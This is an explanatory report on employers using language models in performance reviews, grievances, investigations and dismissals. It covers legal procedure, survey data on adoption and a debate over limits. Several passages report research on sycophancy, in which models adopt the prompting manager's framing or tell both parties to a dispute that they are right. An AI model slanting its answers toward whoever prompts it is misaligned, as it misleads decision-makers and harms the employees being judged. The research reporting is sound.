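# Risks of generative AI in workplace investigations, performance reviews and employee discipline

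## How reviews, grievances, investigations and dismissals work, and what a language model adds

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from a user's instructions, called prompts. The kind that matters most in personnel work is the large language model, which is trained on text to produce text. ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Managers and personnel departments use these tools to write performance reviews, summarize evidence, answer complaints and explain dismissals. An employee's pay, record and job can depend on the resulting documents, and people who did not witness the events later rely on them as an account of what happened.

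### Four processes and their paperwork

Procedures vary by country and company, but an invented British example shows the usual sequence. Ruth Calder handles claims at an insurance company in Leeds.

Each March Calder's manager, Paul Innes, writes a page or two of comments on her year's work and proposes a rating, this year two out of five. Calder may add a self-assessment, colleagues may send comments, and a senior manager may adjust the rating after comparing teams. The review then goes on her file, where whoever sets her bonus or considers her for promotion will look at it. If the company ever argues that she performed badly, lawyers on both sides will want to know what Innes wrote at the time.

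Calder believes Innes marked her down for refusing weekend shifts. She lodges a grievance, a formal complaint to the employer about treatment at work. A British employer should then follow the *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. Employment tribunals, which hear claims against employers, take the Code into account and can raise or cut an award by up to 25 per cent if one side unreasonably failed to follow it. Under the Code, Calder sends a written complaint to a manager who is not its subject. That manager meets her, decides what to do and tells her in writing, often in a letter drafted by personnel staff. If she appeals, a manager with no earlier part in the case should hear the appeal where possible. That manager will start with the complaint and the outcome letter.

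A model may have written the complaint too. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom* reports that some employers blame such complaints for part of a rise in disputes. The employer's duty stays the same. In Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), the employment lawyer Owen John advises employers to follow the normal procedure and focus on the substance of the complaint.

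In June a colleague reports that Calder approved three payments without the second signature that company rules require. The company opens a workplace investigation, an inquiry that gathers evidence about alleged misconduct and makes findings of fact. Acas advises employers to choose an investigator who is not involved in the case, such as another manager or someone from personnel. The investigator pulls the payment records, interviews Calder and her colleagues, and writes a report. According to *Step 6*, Acas' guidance on finishing an investigation, the report should cover which facts the investigator did and did not establish, and any mitigating circumstances. Leaving information out could make the investigation unfair. Personnel staff may advise, but the conclusions should be the investigator's own. The investigator may recommend formal action, informal action or none, but should not take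 part in any discussion of penalties.

Calder and the manager who will chair her disciplinary hearing both receive the report. The manager should be someone other than the investigator where practicable, and probably heard none of the interviews, so they depend on the report and the notes.

Before the hearing, the company writes to Calder with the allegation and its possible consequences, normally enclosing the written evidence. At the hearing she answers the allegation, and she may bring a colleague or a union representative. The chair, who is the decision-maker, decides whether the allegation is true and what sanction follows. Only a manager with the authority to dismiss should do so. If the chair dismisses Calder, the company must tell her the reasons, the date her contract ends, her notice period and her right of appeal. The written reasons, or termination rationale, go first to whoever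 hears the appeal and then, if she sues, to a tribunal. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employee with two years' service can also request a written statement of reasons, which the employer must supply within fourteen days. Either side can use the statement as evidence. If the stated reasons are inadequate or untrue, the tribunal must award the employee two weeks' pay.

Later documents draw on earlier ones. Innes's score of two out of five may be included as background in the investigator's report, and the investigator's findings will be repeated in the dismissal letter. A mistake in the March review can reach a tribunal two years later without anyone having checked it again.

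### When an employer needs a reason

The legal importance of the written reason depends on the country. In Britain, under *Part X Unfair dismissal* of the 1996 Act, the employer must show that it dismissed for a permitted kind of reason, such as conduct or capability. The tribunal then asks whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient. Australia's Fair Work Commission asks whether a dismissal was "harsh, unjust, or unreasonable". According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Unfair dismissal*, it considers whether there was a valid reason and whether the employee had a chance to respond. Most employment in the United States is "at will", which means that in every state except Montana either side can end it at any time for any reason that is not illegal. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* lists exceptions for people with signed contracts,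 union agreements or public-sector jobs. Illegal reasons include discrimination and retaliation for reporting unsafe practices. An American employer could therefore dismiss Calder without a good reason, but any reason it wrote down could still become evidence in a discrimination claim.

New recruits have less protection. Australian employees need six months' service before they can claim unfair dismissal, or twelve months at a firm with fewer than fifteen staff. British employees currently need two years. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal (2026), this will fall to six months on 1 January 2027, both for claiming unfair dismissal and for requesting written reasons, and the cap on compensation will end the same day. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that ministers have made the regulations fixing the date. Many more British dismissal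 letters will then be open to challenge at a tribunal.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

Suppose Innes had asked a language model for help with the March review by typing "write a review for a claims handler who is slow and not a team player" and attaching last year's review and a few emails. The software would have joined his instruction and the files into one long sequence of text. The model uses patterns from its training data to calculate how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the review is complete. In *Generative AI and dismissal*, the lawyers Rhodes and Hornsey (2026) call these tools "statistical next best‑word generators", a blunt but fair description of the last step. The output is fluent because the training text was mostly fluent, so its fluency doesn't show that anyone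 has checked it against Calder's file.

The best-known failure is hallucination, a statement in a model's output that is false or has no basis in the material it was given. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. It follows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and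 nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

The date of Calder's last warning is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. It isn't in the training text, and if it is also missing from the attached files, a model asked for her disciplinary history may invent a plausible date. Attaching the right file helps but doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because models can also contradict the text they are given. When Kalai and colleagues asked one 2025 model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time, although there is only one. Their analysis also covers models that search documents or reason at length before answering. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, along with evidence that models have usable internal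 signals of their own uncertainty. Neither result gives the error rate on a personnel file, which has to be measured by testing.

A summary can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. A one-page summary of forty pages of interviews leaves out nearly everything, which may include the only witness's comment that the whole team skipped the second signature. Rhodes and Hornsey list omitted context, misstated evidence and unsupported assumptions as faults that can undermine a dismissal.

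A language model may also slant its answers through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the view or framing of the person prompting it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) links this to training on human ratings, since the people who rate answers may favour agreeable ones. The user doesn't have to state an opinion to trigger it. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to approach "my difficult coworker" and gets advice that assumes the coworker is difficult. The eight models in the study, all since superseded, accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of replies to requests for personal advice, against 60 per cent for human respondents. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) describes experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when the prompt was not a question, and higher again when it was in the first person,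 so "I find Calder uncooperative" is a riskier prompt than "Is Calder uncooperative?"

Newer models are still sycophantic. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave each model every dispute twice, told once from each side. A model counted as sycophantic when it told both narrators they were not in the wrong. DeepSeek's model did so in 43 per cent of the pairs on its consumer website and in 82.3 per cent through the interface for software developers. These rates do not carry over to a grievance, because the disputes were between friends and relatives and the models had to answer without explanation. But the same thing could happen in a grievance if Innes and Calder each described the weekend shifts to a chatbot, which might tell both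 of them they were in the right.

Cautious wording does little to protect against a one-sided answer. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a small study of ambiguous social situations, 63 of 72 responses used phrases such as "it seems" but built the whole answer around one interpretation. In the study's teacher–student scenarios, the models sided with the narrator in four of nine first-person versions and in none of the nine third-person versions. These samples are very small, but a manager describing a subordinate is in much the same position as a teacher describing a student.

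### Four tasks for a model

The harm these faults cause depends on the model's job. In Calder's case, it could do any of four jobs. It could transcribe her interview or summarise the emails, draft a letter based on a decision a manager had already made, or recommend a rating or a sanction. It could also make the decision itself, meaning that its output takes effect without any person reaching a separate conclusion.

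Lawyers who advise employers are fairly comfortable with using AI to summarise and draft, within limits. In *Using AI in Work Investigations*, an article for the personnel association SHRM, Knight and Gray (2025) see a use for automatic note-taking, template letters and summaries of long grievances. They warn that transcription software often gets names wrong and struggles with strong accents, and they insist that a person must weigh the evidence and decide the outcome. Rhodes and Hornsey are stricter about disciplinary cases. They say the decision-maker should personally review the evidence and decide which allegations are proved, and why, before asking a model to help with the letter. The prompt should then include the decision and the reasons for it.

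In practice these tasks overlap. "Summarise the evidence against Calder" is a request for a one-sided summary. If Innes asks for a draft review before deciding on a rating, then gives a two because the draft sounds lukewarm, he has followed a recommendation he didn't ask for. The Code does not mention AI. Acas (2026) consulted on a replacement between July and September, and asked whether the Code or its accompanying guidance should address AI in disciplinary and grievance cases.

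### Public chatbots, built-in tools and scoring systems

Innes might do all this by pasting his notes into a public chatbot through his personal account. The company then has no record of the prompt, and the model has only his version of events. Knight and Gray say that personal data and confidential information should never go into a public tool. Innes could instead use a tool inside the company's personnel software, which can draw on Calder's recorded goals, earlier reviews and colleagues' comments. That tool runs under standing instructions from the vendor or the employer, and the employer can keep a log of its use.

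Whether a model is reached through a consumer app or through developer access may also affect its slant. Besides testing the paired disputes, Klem and Peters scored replies for validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing. Consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than developer access to the corresponding models, with odds up to 7.56 times as high, though DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on the paired disputes. Software vendors typically build on developer access, but the study did not test the instructions they add, so it does not establish whether built-in tools are less sycophantic than consumer apps.

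Some employers use scoring systems, a different technology that ranks staff by counts such as claims closed per hour, calls answered or minutes logged in. These systems can measure the wrong things or weight them badly, so Calder may rank low because she gets the complicated claims. A language model's typical errors are inventing an incident or writing a paragraph that leans towards Innes's opinion. The legal rules for the two technologies can also differ. A product can combine them by passing a ranking to a language model, which may turn "bottom tenth for claims closed" into a paragraph about Calder's attitude.

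## How widely employers use language models for these tasks

Calder's insurer is invented, but several large companies already run built-in review tools like those Innes might have used. The best-documented tools use a model to write the text and leave the judgement to a manager. Outsiders have little way of knowing how closely managers follow that division. Survey estimates of the share of managers who use AI to manage their staff range from a third to about 60 per cent.

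### Review tools at JPMorgan, Citi, BCG and Meta

JPMorgan Chase has the clearest published limits. Its supervisors may use an internal chatbot to help write reviews, but the bank's guidelines forbid using AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Carrier Management (2025). Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that the bank calls the output a "starting point" and holds employees responsible for what they submit. The rule depends on managers obeying it, and it doesn't prevent a manager from basing a score on the chatbot's draft, as Innes might.

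Since October 2025, Citi Performance Assist has collected information about an employee from the bank's internal systems and used it to write a first draft of the manager's evaluation. Patricia Gould, who heads pay and benefits at Citi, told HR Dive that managers remain "fully responsible" for reviewing, adjusting and finalising the text. In Financial Planning's *Citi looks to AI to help bosses write performance reviews*, chief executive Jane Fraser presents the tool as a way to eliminate a dreaded annual chore. But that chore included deciding which emails, figures and comments mattered, and the software now makes the first selection for managers who start from its draft.

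Citi employees can opt out of having their manager use AI, and Gould said that fewer than one per cent had done so, which she took as a sign of comfort. That is weak evidence of comfort, because opting out takes effort and may look like a complaint about the boss. At Boston Consulting Group (BCG), nobody may use AI in a performance review unless the person under review opts in. Alicia Pittman, who chairs BCG's people function, said on a podcast from BCG (2025) that the "vast, vast majority" agree. She gave no figure, and a junior consultant may find it awkward to refuse, but opting in at least requires the employee to act.

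BCG has two tools for reviews. PRIME turns a project leader's notes into a structured draft, and ChatPDG helps managers in departments such as marketing write year-end reviews. Pittman said PRIME also prompts managers for specific examples and for a balance of strengths and weaknesses. Her team spent about six weeks on a first version before showing it to BCG's responsible-AI group, which made them start again with different data rules, prompts and tests.

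The American Association for Physician Leadership has published an article saying that BCG's assistant "reportedly" cuts review-writing time by 40 per cent. BCG reports in *A Promise That Brings AI to Life Responsibly* that PRIME saves about 27,000 hours a year across 65,000 feedback forms, or 25 minutes a form, and that ChatPDG users report saving an average of 80 minutes per review. The 25-minute saving is compatible with the 40 per cent figure if a form used to take about an hour. Two-thirds of ChatPDG users also say that it improved their reviews, though they were assessing their own writing.

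In a memo, Meta's head of people announced an "AI Performance Assistant" to help staff write reviews, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. Some employees were already drafting their reviews with Metamate, the company's internal chatbot. Meta had also planned to grade employees on their own use of AI, but WIRED has since reported that evaluations will no longer depend on how much employees use it.

Even software that only summarises feedback can inform promotion decisions. Accenture has a tool that coaches employees on the feedback they give colleagues, saves the responses and combines them into a summary. The company's HR chief told Morse (2025), in *Accenture's top HR chief says company's AI tool helped employees*, that she finds these summaries "really helpful" when she discusses talent with the chief executive before promotion rounds, so an omission from a summary can affect who gets promoted.

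Some vendors sell software that rates employees. Rippling, a payroll company, offers Talent Signal, which analyses a new employee's first 90 days of output, such as code or answers to customers, and labels the person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". The manager can respond with a thumbs up or down. Talent Signal belongs with the scoring systems described earlier. JPMorgan's rules would not allow a manager to use such a label as a performance score.

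Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) found it unclear whether companies mostly use AI as a writing aid or rely on it for judgement. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the outlet that a company paying for such tools probably wants to save its managers some time.

### The US government's weekly emails

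In February 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management emailed government employees asking for about five bullet points on what they had accomplished in the past week. Elon Musk, then leading the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), posted that he would treat silence as a resignation. Three unnamed sources told NBC News that the replies would go into a large language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". According to the report, reprinted by NBC Bay Area as *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, this was why the email asked people not to send links or attachments. Musk denied that a language model would process the replies, as Baio reported in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*.

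In July 2025 the agency's new director, Scott Kupor, confirmed part of the story. He said in FedScoop's *OPM’s Scott Kupor* that the use of AI on the emails had been "very light" and "probably some summarization". He had been in the job for about two weeks, and the work had begun long before he arrived. He also said that the agency forwarded replies to any department that wanted them, but he did not say what the departments did with them. The agency ended the programme in August, according to FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers* and CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*.

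A model therefore probably summarised some of the replies. The NBC and FedScoop reports do not identify anyone who lost a job because of a model's output, and the agency told departments within days of the first email that replying was voluntary, so the episode is poor evidence that the government let AI choose whom to dismiss.

### What share of managers use AI on their staff

The most widely repeated number comes from *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, an online survey of 1,342 US managers that the career website Resume Builder launched in June 2025. It reported that six in ten managers rely on AI to make decisions about their direct reports, then gave the shares of "these managers" who use AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs and terminations.

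Those later percentages are shares of the managers who used AI for decisions about staff. About 65 per cent of the sample used AI at work, and 94 per cent of that group used it for decisions about staff, which is 61 per cent of everyone surveyed. Of these, 64 per cent said they used AI to determine terminations. That is about 38 per cent of all the managers (0.60 × 0.64, using the rounded figure of 60 per cent). The last column below uses the same calculation.

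| Decision | Share of managers who use AI for staff decisions | Share of all managers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Raises | 78% | about 47% |
| Promotions | 77% | about 46% |
| Layoffs | 66% | about 40% |
| Terminations | 64% | about 38% |

Resume Builder's opening sentence is less precise and could mean that the percentages are of everyone who uses AI at work, which would make the figure for terminations 42 per cent. On either reading, the headline's "half of managers" is roughly right for promotions but too high for firing.

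Several outlets omitted that the survey's percentages covered only managers who use AI at work. The business newspaper CNYBJ wrote that "78 percent of managers use AI to determine raises". The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Who Deserves This Promotion?*, summarising a Business Journals article, gave the figure as "78% of those surveyed". 99.7 WTN's *Poll* (2025), a radio station's copy of a Newsmax story, said that most managers use AI when deciding whom to fire. An earlier HR Dive story made a smaller error. It applied the 94 per cent figure to managers who use AI at work, but gave their share as "6 in 10" when the survey found 65 per cent. Gilman's *Your manager might be asking AI* (2025) made the base clear with the phrase "Out of this cohort".

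The survey's most alarming result also covers only managers who use AI to manage people. Of these, 5 per cent said they let AI make decisions without human input all the time, and 16 per cent said they often do. Together they make up about 13 per cent of all managers surveyed, including about 3 per cent who said "all the time". That would still be a lot of managers, if the answers mean what they appear to mean.

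Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* points out that the survey data do not show whether managers were organising material for reviews or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. A manager who had a chatbot tidy up a letter about a pay rise could reasonably tick "raises". Among respondents who used AI to manage their teams, 97 per cent said they used it for training materials, 94 per cent for development plans, 91 per cent to assess performance and 88 per cent to draft performance improvement plans, which set targets for an employee whose work has fallen short. Such high figures across the list probably reflect general enthusiasm for AI as much as particular uses.

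The sample is skewed in the same direction. Respondents needed a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree (a two-year college qualification), which would exclude many supervisors in shops and warehouses. Resume Builder also benefits from the attention that a startling number brings. The law firm Proskauer began its commentary with "If a recent survey is to be believed", and that caution seems warranted.

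The survey is more useful on which tools managers choose. Among managers who use AI, 53 per cent relied mainly on ChatGPT, 29 per cent on Microsoft's Copilot and 16 per cent on Google's Gemini. Most were therefore using general-purpose products without the purpose-built prompts and controls that BCG described, although their company may well have supplied the Copilot or ChatGPT account. Only 32 per cent of those using AI to manage people had received formal training in how to do so ethically.

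A newer survey found lower use of AI for a narrower task. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, published in October 2026, cites a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway. Of these managers, 33 per cent had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, 31 per cent to resolve team conflicts and 27 per cent to help with uncomfortable conversations. Resume Builder's figure of 91 per cent for assessing performance, from more than a year earlier, is equivalent to about 55 per cent of all the managers it surveyed.

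TechRadar says the 33 per cent is down from 41 per cent in "a similar survey" the year before, but doesn't name that survey. The earlier question was about drafting or revising a review, while Headway's also covered feedback, so the difference in wording should have made the newer figure higher. In a random sample of 1,000, chance would account for about three points either way. That is too little to explain the eight-point gap, but differences in who answered could easily explain it. The drop therefore doesn't show that managers are giving up on AI, and there is no good reason to treat either figure as the true rate.

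### What employers report about their personnel departments

Surveys of personnel departments measure whether the organisation has adopted AI. SHRM surveyed its research panel of personnel professionals in December 2025, and 39 per cent said their department had AI in place. Recruiting was the most common area, at 27 per cent. Employee experience was fourth, at 14 per cent, and performance management was not in the top four. Labour and employee relations, which covers grievances and misconduct, was among the areas with the least adoption.

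HR Acuity's *Workplace Risk is Rising Faster Than Companies Can Respond* (2026), a survey of 274 US organisations, reported a much higher figure, with 70 per cent of employee relations teams having "experimented with or actively deployed" AI during 2025. The most common uses were drafting investigation reports, with human review required (46 per cent), and summarising interview transcripts (45 per cent). The announcement does not make clear whether those are shares of all teams or only of the ones using AI. In the second case, about 32 per cent of all teams draft investigation reports with AI.

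Employer size explains part of the gap between the two surveys' results. Every organisation in HR Acuity's sample had at least 1,000 employees, whereas SHRM included firms with as few as two. In SHRM's data, 60 per cent of organisations with 5,000 or more employees used AI in HR, compared with 33 per cent of those with fewer than 100. But size cannot explain all of the gap, because SHRM's 60 per cent covers any use in HR, including job adverts, while HR Acuity's 70 per cent covers only employee relations.

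The word "experimented" probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two surveys. HR Acuity would count a team that had once tried pasting a transcript into a chatbot, but the same team might well tell SHRM that it had adopted nothing. HR Acuity also sells software for managing investigations, so it benefits when employers think their competitors have moved ahead. Organisations that answer a vendor's questionnaire about employee relations may also be keener on such technology than most. The stated margin of error of 5.9 percentage points covers only random sampling error.

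SHRM also has a stake in the findings, since it sells an AI credential for personnel staff and urges employers in its report to adopt the technology. That would give it a reason to report a high number, which makes its low one somewhat more believable. But the report is careless. It gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in the main text and 1,722 in the methodology, and SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large.

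HR Acuity's results point to real growth in AI use among large American employers. In its *Ninth Annual Employee Relations Benchmark Study*, published in 2025, 44 per cent of organisations reported no AI use in employee relations, which the company defined as having no active projects or conversations about it. The other 56 per cent therefore included some that had only discussed it. A year later, 70 per cent had at least tried it. Because the wording changed, these figures can't give an exact growth rate, but the rise was probably larger than they suggest. Over the same period, the share of teams using AI to find trends across cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent.

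HR departments' survey answers are also weak evidence of what managers do on their own. SHRM's respondents could truthfully report no AI in performance management while a manager in the same organisation was pasting notes into ChatGPT. Policies may not cover such use either, because only 49 per cent of the organisations in SHRM's survey that used AI, or were about to pilot it, had a policy governing its use by staff.

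A third is a reasonable but rough estimate of the share of managers who use language models to draft reviews and feedback. Many large American employers have tried AI in investigations, and a smaller, unknown number use it routinely. The 38 per cent figure for terminations is best treated as an upper limit on the share of managers who let a model influence whom they dismiss. Resume Builder and HR Acuity surveyed American employers, so their percentages cannot be applied to Britain or Australia.

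### What investigation software now offers

Employers can now buy AI software built for investigations instead of improvising with a chatbot. On 23 November 2026 SpeakUp, which provides ethics and compliance software to more than 750 organisations, launched SpeakUp Investigate. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SpeakUp launches AI tool for internal investigations*, it handles a case from the first report to the final finding. The AI checks a report against company policies, links it to related allegations, drafts replies to the person who made it and assigns tasks. Investigators can split one report into separate allegations, each with its own evidence and findings, or combine several reports into one investigation.

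In Calder's case, the software would read the payment records and interview notes together, connect related evidence and flag contradictions. It would build the investigation report as evidence came in and cite the source of each finding. An assistant would summarize the case and suggest next steps and questions for the next interview.

Some of this work is clerical, but suggesting whom to question and about what is a recommendation that can shape the evidence before anyone assesses it. A report written as the case proceeds also gives the investigator an account to defend before all the witnesses have been interviewed. That makes it harder to follow Acas's advice that the conclusions should be the investigator's own.

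The citations are an advantage over a public chatbot because the manager chairing Calder's hearing could check a finding against the interview it cites. SpeakUp's head of product, Miguel de Rojas, said that investigators need to show what they relied on and explain how they weighed it. A citation shows what they relied on, but not how they weighed it or what evidence the report left out.

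## Three views on how much a model should do

Employers have to decide how much of a review or an investigation to leave to a model. Some researchers, lawyers and software makers want models to help assess people, because managers do it badly and slowly. Many employment lawyers and professional investigators would let a model draft and summarise but leave every finding to a person. Trade unions and their allies in legislatures want the law to set the limits, because workers often can't see what the software did or challenge it.

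### Letting models help assess people

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reviews decades of research and describes two common errors in managers' ratings. Managers rarely use the bottom two scores on a five-point scale and give far more high scores than low ones (leniency). They also cluster their scores around the middle (centrality). An employer that gives nearly everyone a three or a four will struggle to tell whom to promote, and its staff have less reason to work for a better score. Calder's two is also rarer and more damaging than it looks.

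Sympathy is one cause of inaccurate ratings. Rilke and Sliwka draw on an economic theory from the 1990s in which a supervisor wants to rate accurately but also cares what happens to the employee, so the two aims conflict. Managers also misread the evidence. One very good month may be luck, so a careful rater would weigh it against what is typical for the job, a method called Bayesian updating. Individual managers stray far from that standard. A model has no personal ties to the team and doesn't have to work beside an employee after giving her a low rating. In Rilke and Sliwka's experiments, a model rated more accurately than people when it had objective figures to work from, but when it had no clear standard to apply, it rated too generously and too close to the middle of the scale, as people do.

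In *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (2026), Dellarocas, who teaches information systems at Boston University, writes that managers describe the same work very differently depending on whom they like, what they remember and how well they tell a story. He thinks most companies use their tools for the wrong part of the job, and mentions Citi, JPMorgan and BCG. He argues that a drafting tool gives every review the same confident tone, which makes it harder for a reader to notice when a manager had little evidence.

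Innes would instead have the model search the work records for occasions when Calder changed the direction of a project or helped someone solve a technical problem. He would not ask it to draft the review. The search might find a complicated claim that she rescued, which a count of closed claims would miss. It would exclude private messages, and each example would link to the original document. Calder would see the examples first and choose which ones went into her review.

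Dellarocas says that AI "should never generate performance ratings", so he wants a model to find the evidence and a manager to interpret it. The software would still make the first selection of evidence, as Citi's does. The plan could also make leniency worse, because the searches he suggests look for achievements and Calder is unlikely to choose examples that embarrass her.

Supporters also point to managers' lack of time. In a Bloomberg story republished by Carrier Management, executives and management experts say that AI can save time and even produce more useful feedback than a boss working alone, but they warn that relying on it too heavily could turn reviews into "workslop", or quick, poor-quality AI output. An article in Fast Company Middle East is more enthusiastic about software that gives feedback all year, "never forgets" and could make evaluation less political. But it also describes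 how such tools could mistake a drop in typing speed for a loss of interest in the job.

Delay is a better argument for using AI in investigations, where an employee may spend months under suspicion. The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers notes that the safety regulator in New South Wales issued notices to the state's education department because slow investigations exposed staff to psychological hazards. The firm thinks AI could reduce some delays, though not those caused by a witness's unexpected leave. In *Navigating The Use Of AI Tools In Workplace Investigations*, the lawyers Knapp, Panek and Samuel (2025) go much further, writing that properly vetted tools can interview witnesses and draw conclusions, as well as analyse evidence and draft the report.

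Software makers have a financial interest in this argument, since they can charge more for a product that does more of a manager's job. Rippling already sells one that labels new employees after 90 days. Other vendors prefer to leave more of that job to the manager.

### Leaving every finding to a person

Jacqueline Schafer runs Clearbrief, which sells AI software for writing investigation reports. The software builds timelines, drafts the factual parts of a report and links each statement to its source. It leaves the conclusions blank and highlights the places where the investigator has to decide. In SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative*, Schafer says that a model shouldn't make even an initial assessment of who is credible or what the outcome should be, because its suggestion could sway the investigator. Her view deserves some attention because she is arguing for a smaller role for her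 own product, although the limit also reassures cautious buyers. SHRM has its own reason to promote her, because Clearbrief belongs to a start-up programme run by SHRM's venture capital arm.

In Britain this view has a legal basis. When an employee claims that a dismissal for misconduct was unfair, tribunals apply the Burchell test, which requires, among other things, that the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for that belief. Rhodes and Hornsey point out that language models "cannot form a belief", so the manager who chairs Calder's hearing has to form one from the evidence. Reading a model's conclusion and agreeing with it may not be enough, because the tribunal will ask what informed the decision at the time. Rhodes and Hornsey compare the risk to cases in which personnel staff improperly influenced a disciplinary decision.

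That reasoning would hold even if the model were never wrong. American lawyers, who mostly advise on at-will employment, worry more about errors and bias. Lauren Hicks, who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that if a review is flawed, every later decision "inherits that bias". Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that a model can tell fair criticism from unfair. If a colleague with a grudge complains about Calder, Innes may know about the grudge and discount the complaint, though he may also have a grudge of his own. A model may summarise the complaint along with everything else.

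Professional investigators put a lot of weight on the interview. The Association of Workplace Investigators' *Guiding Principles*, last revised in 2014, before today's chatbots existed, recommend seeing witnesses in person whenever feasible and call the interview a "unique opportunity to assess witness credibility". Investigators should also record how they reached their decision, which is hard to do if the reasoning happened inside a model. An SHRM article on AI-drafted complaints gives an example in which the written complaint was polished but the spoken account was disjointed, and the investigator had to work out why. A model given only the written complaint would have missed the discrepancy.

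This argument assumes that people are good at judging honesty face to face, a factual claim that needs evidence. The argument may also apply to less of the job than investigators think. Schafer lists tone of voice, omissions and contradictions over time among the signs that software can't reduce to a formula. But in *AI in Workplace Investigations*, the investigation firm Van Dermyden Makus (VM) says it believes AI can already highlight contradictions between witnesses. VM had built its own tool but was slow to use it in client work because, it wrote, "we bear a tremendous responsibility with every finding we make".

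People who hold this view disagree about how early a model may be used. Oppenheimer Investigations Group's *AI Considerations in Investigations* (2025) describes investigators who ask a model for two drafts of the findings, one that upholds the allegations and one that rejects them, to find evidence they might have overlooked. Schafer would presumably call that a first pass. Asking for both versions guards against a one-sided prompt, but it could also make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Dellarocas sees much the same problem in AI-written reviews.

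Mesco, Ayers and colleagues (2026), in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, also like AI as a check on the investigator's blind spots. But they want very little of it when the investigator is defining the issues, because a mistake there could affect the whole case. VM, however, thinks AI could help identify the allegations and set the initial scope. In Calder's case, the scope determines whether the inquiry covers only her three payments or also whether the whole team skipped the second signature. If it covers only her payments, she might look like a rule-breaker even if everyone else did the same.

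Mesco and colleagues write that AI is no replacement for a human touch, "at least not yet". A better model could therefore change their minds, but Rhodes and Hornsey's objection would still stand, because they argue that the law requires a person's belief. Lawyers and investigators who want people to keep making these judgements also have a commercial interest, since they charge for making them.

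### Setting the limits in law

JPMorgan could change its ban on AI-assigned scores at any time, and an employee whose manager ignored the ban might never find out. Unions and their allies therefore want rules that employers can't waive. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a former secretary-treasurer of the Communications Workers of America union told a US House subcommittee that discipline and discharge are moving into "opaque systems that workers cannot meaningfully access or challenge". *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, evidence to a parliamentary committee from Britain's union federation, the TUC, adds that this opacity makes discrimination harder to detect or contest. Calder's dismissal letter, for example, won't mention that the chair asked a chatbot for a summary of the evidence against her.

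In April 2026, a California Senate committee considered Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses" bill. McNerney said that people who apply "judgment, context, and compassion" should decide whether to fire or discipline someone (CalMatters transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement*, 2026). Shane Gusman of the Teamsters union described cameras that report a driver as drowsy when the driver has only turned to watch a pedestrian, leaving the driver to persuade the employer that the machine is wrong.

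Senator Dave Cortese was more interested in accountability. He said that a person who oversees the system can come to a disciplinary hearing and testify under oath about what happened and who was at fault, and he asked the bill's opponents how a machine could do that. His question also applies to careless human reviewers. A manager who relied on the system's output could testify, as an employer might point out, but a manager who only accepted a recommendation can't explain the reasons for it.

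Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, agreed that "there should be a human in the loop". She objected that the bill, at that stage, applied even when a tool merely assisted with a decision. Hoffman gave the example of software that repeatedly flags unsafe forklift driving. A manager goes to watch and sees nothing wrong, but the alerts start again after the manager leaves. As she read the bill, the employer couldn't discipline the driver because nobody had corroborated the alerts. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September requires corroboration when an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Chamber still opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

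Most of the unions' examples involve monitoring and scoring systems. Yvonne Fernandez of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which co-sponsored the bill, told the committee about Amazon's warehouses, where software flags workers who exceed their allotted time off and reportedly generates the dismissal paperwork. For other kinds of AI, she relied on the Resume Builder survey, saying that a fifth of employers who use AI for such decisions let it make the final decision without human involvement. Most of those managers had said they do this "often" rather than "all the time".

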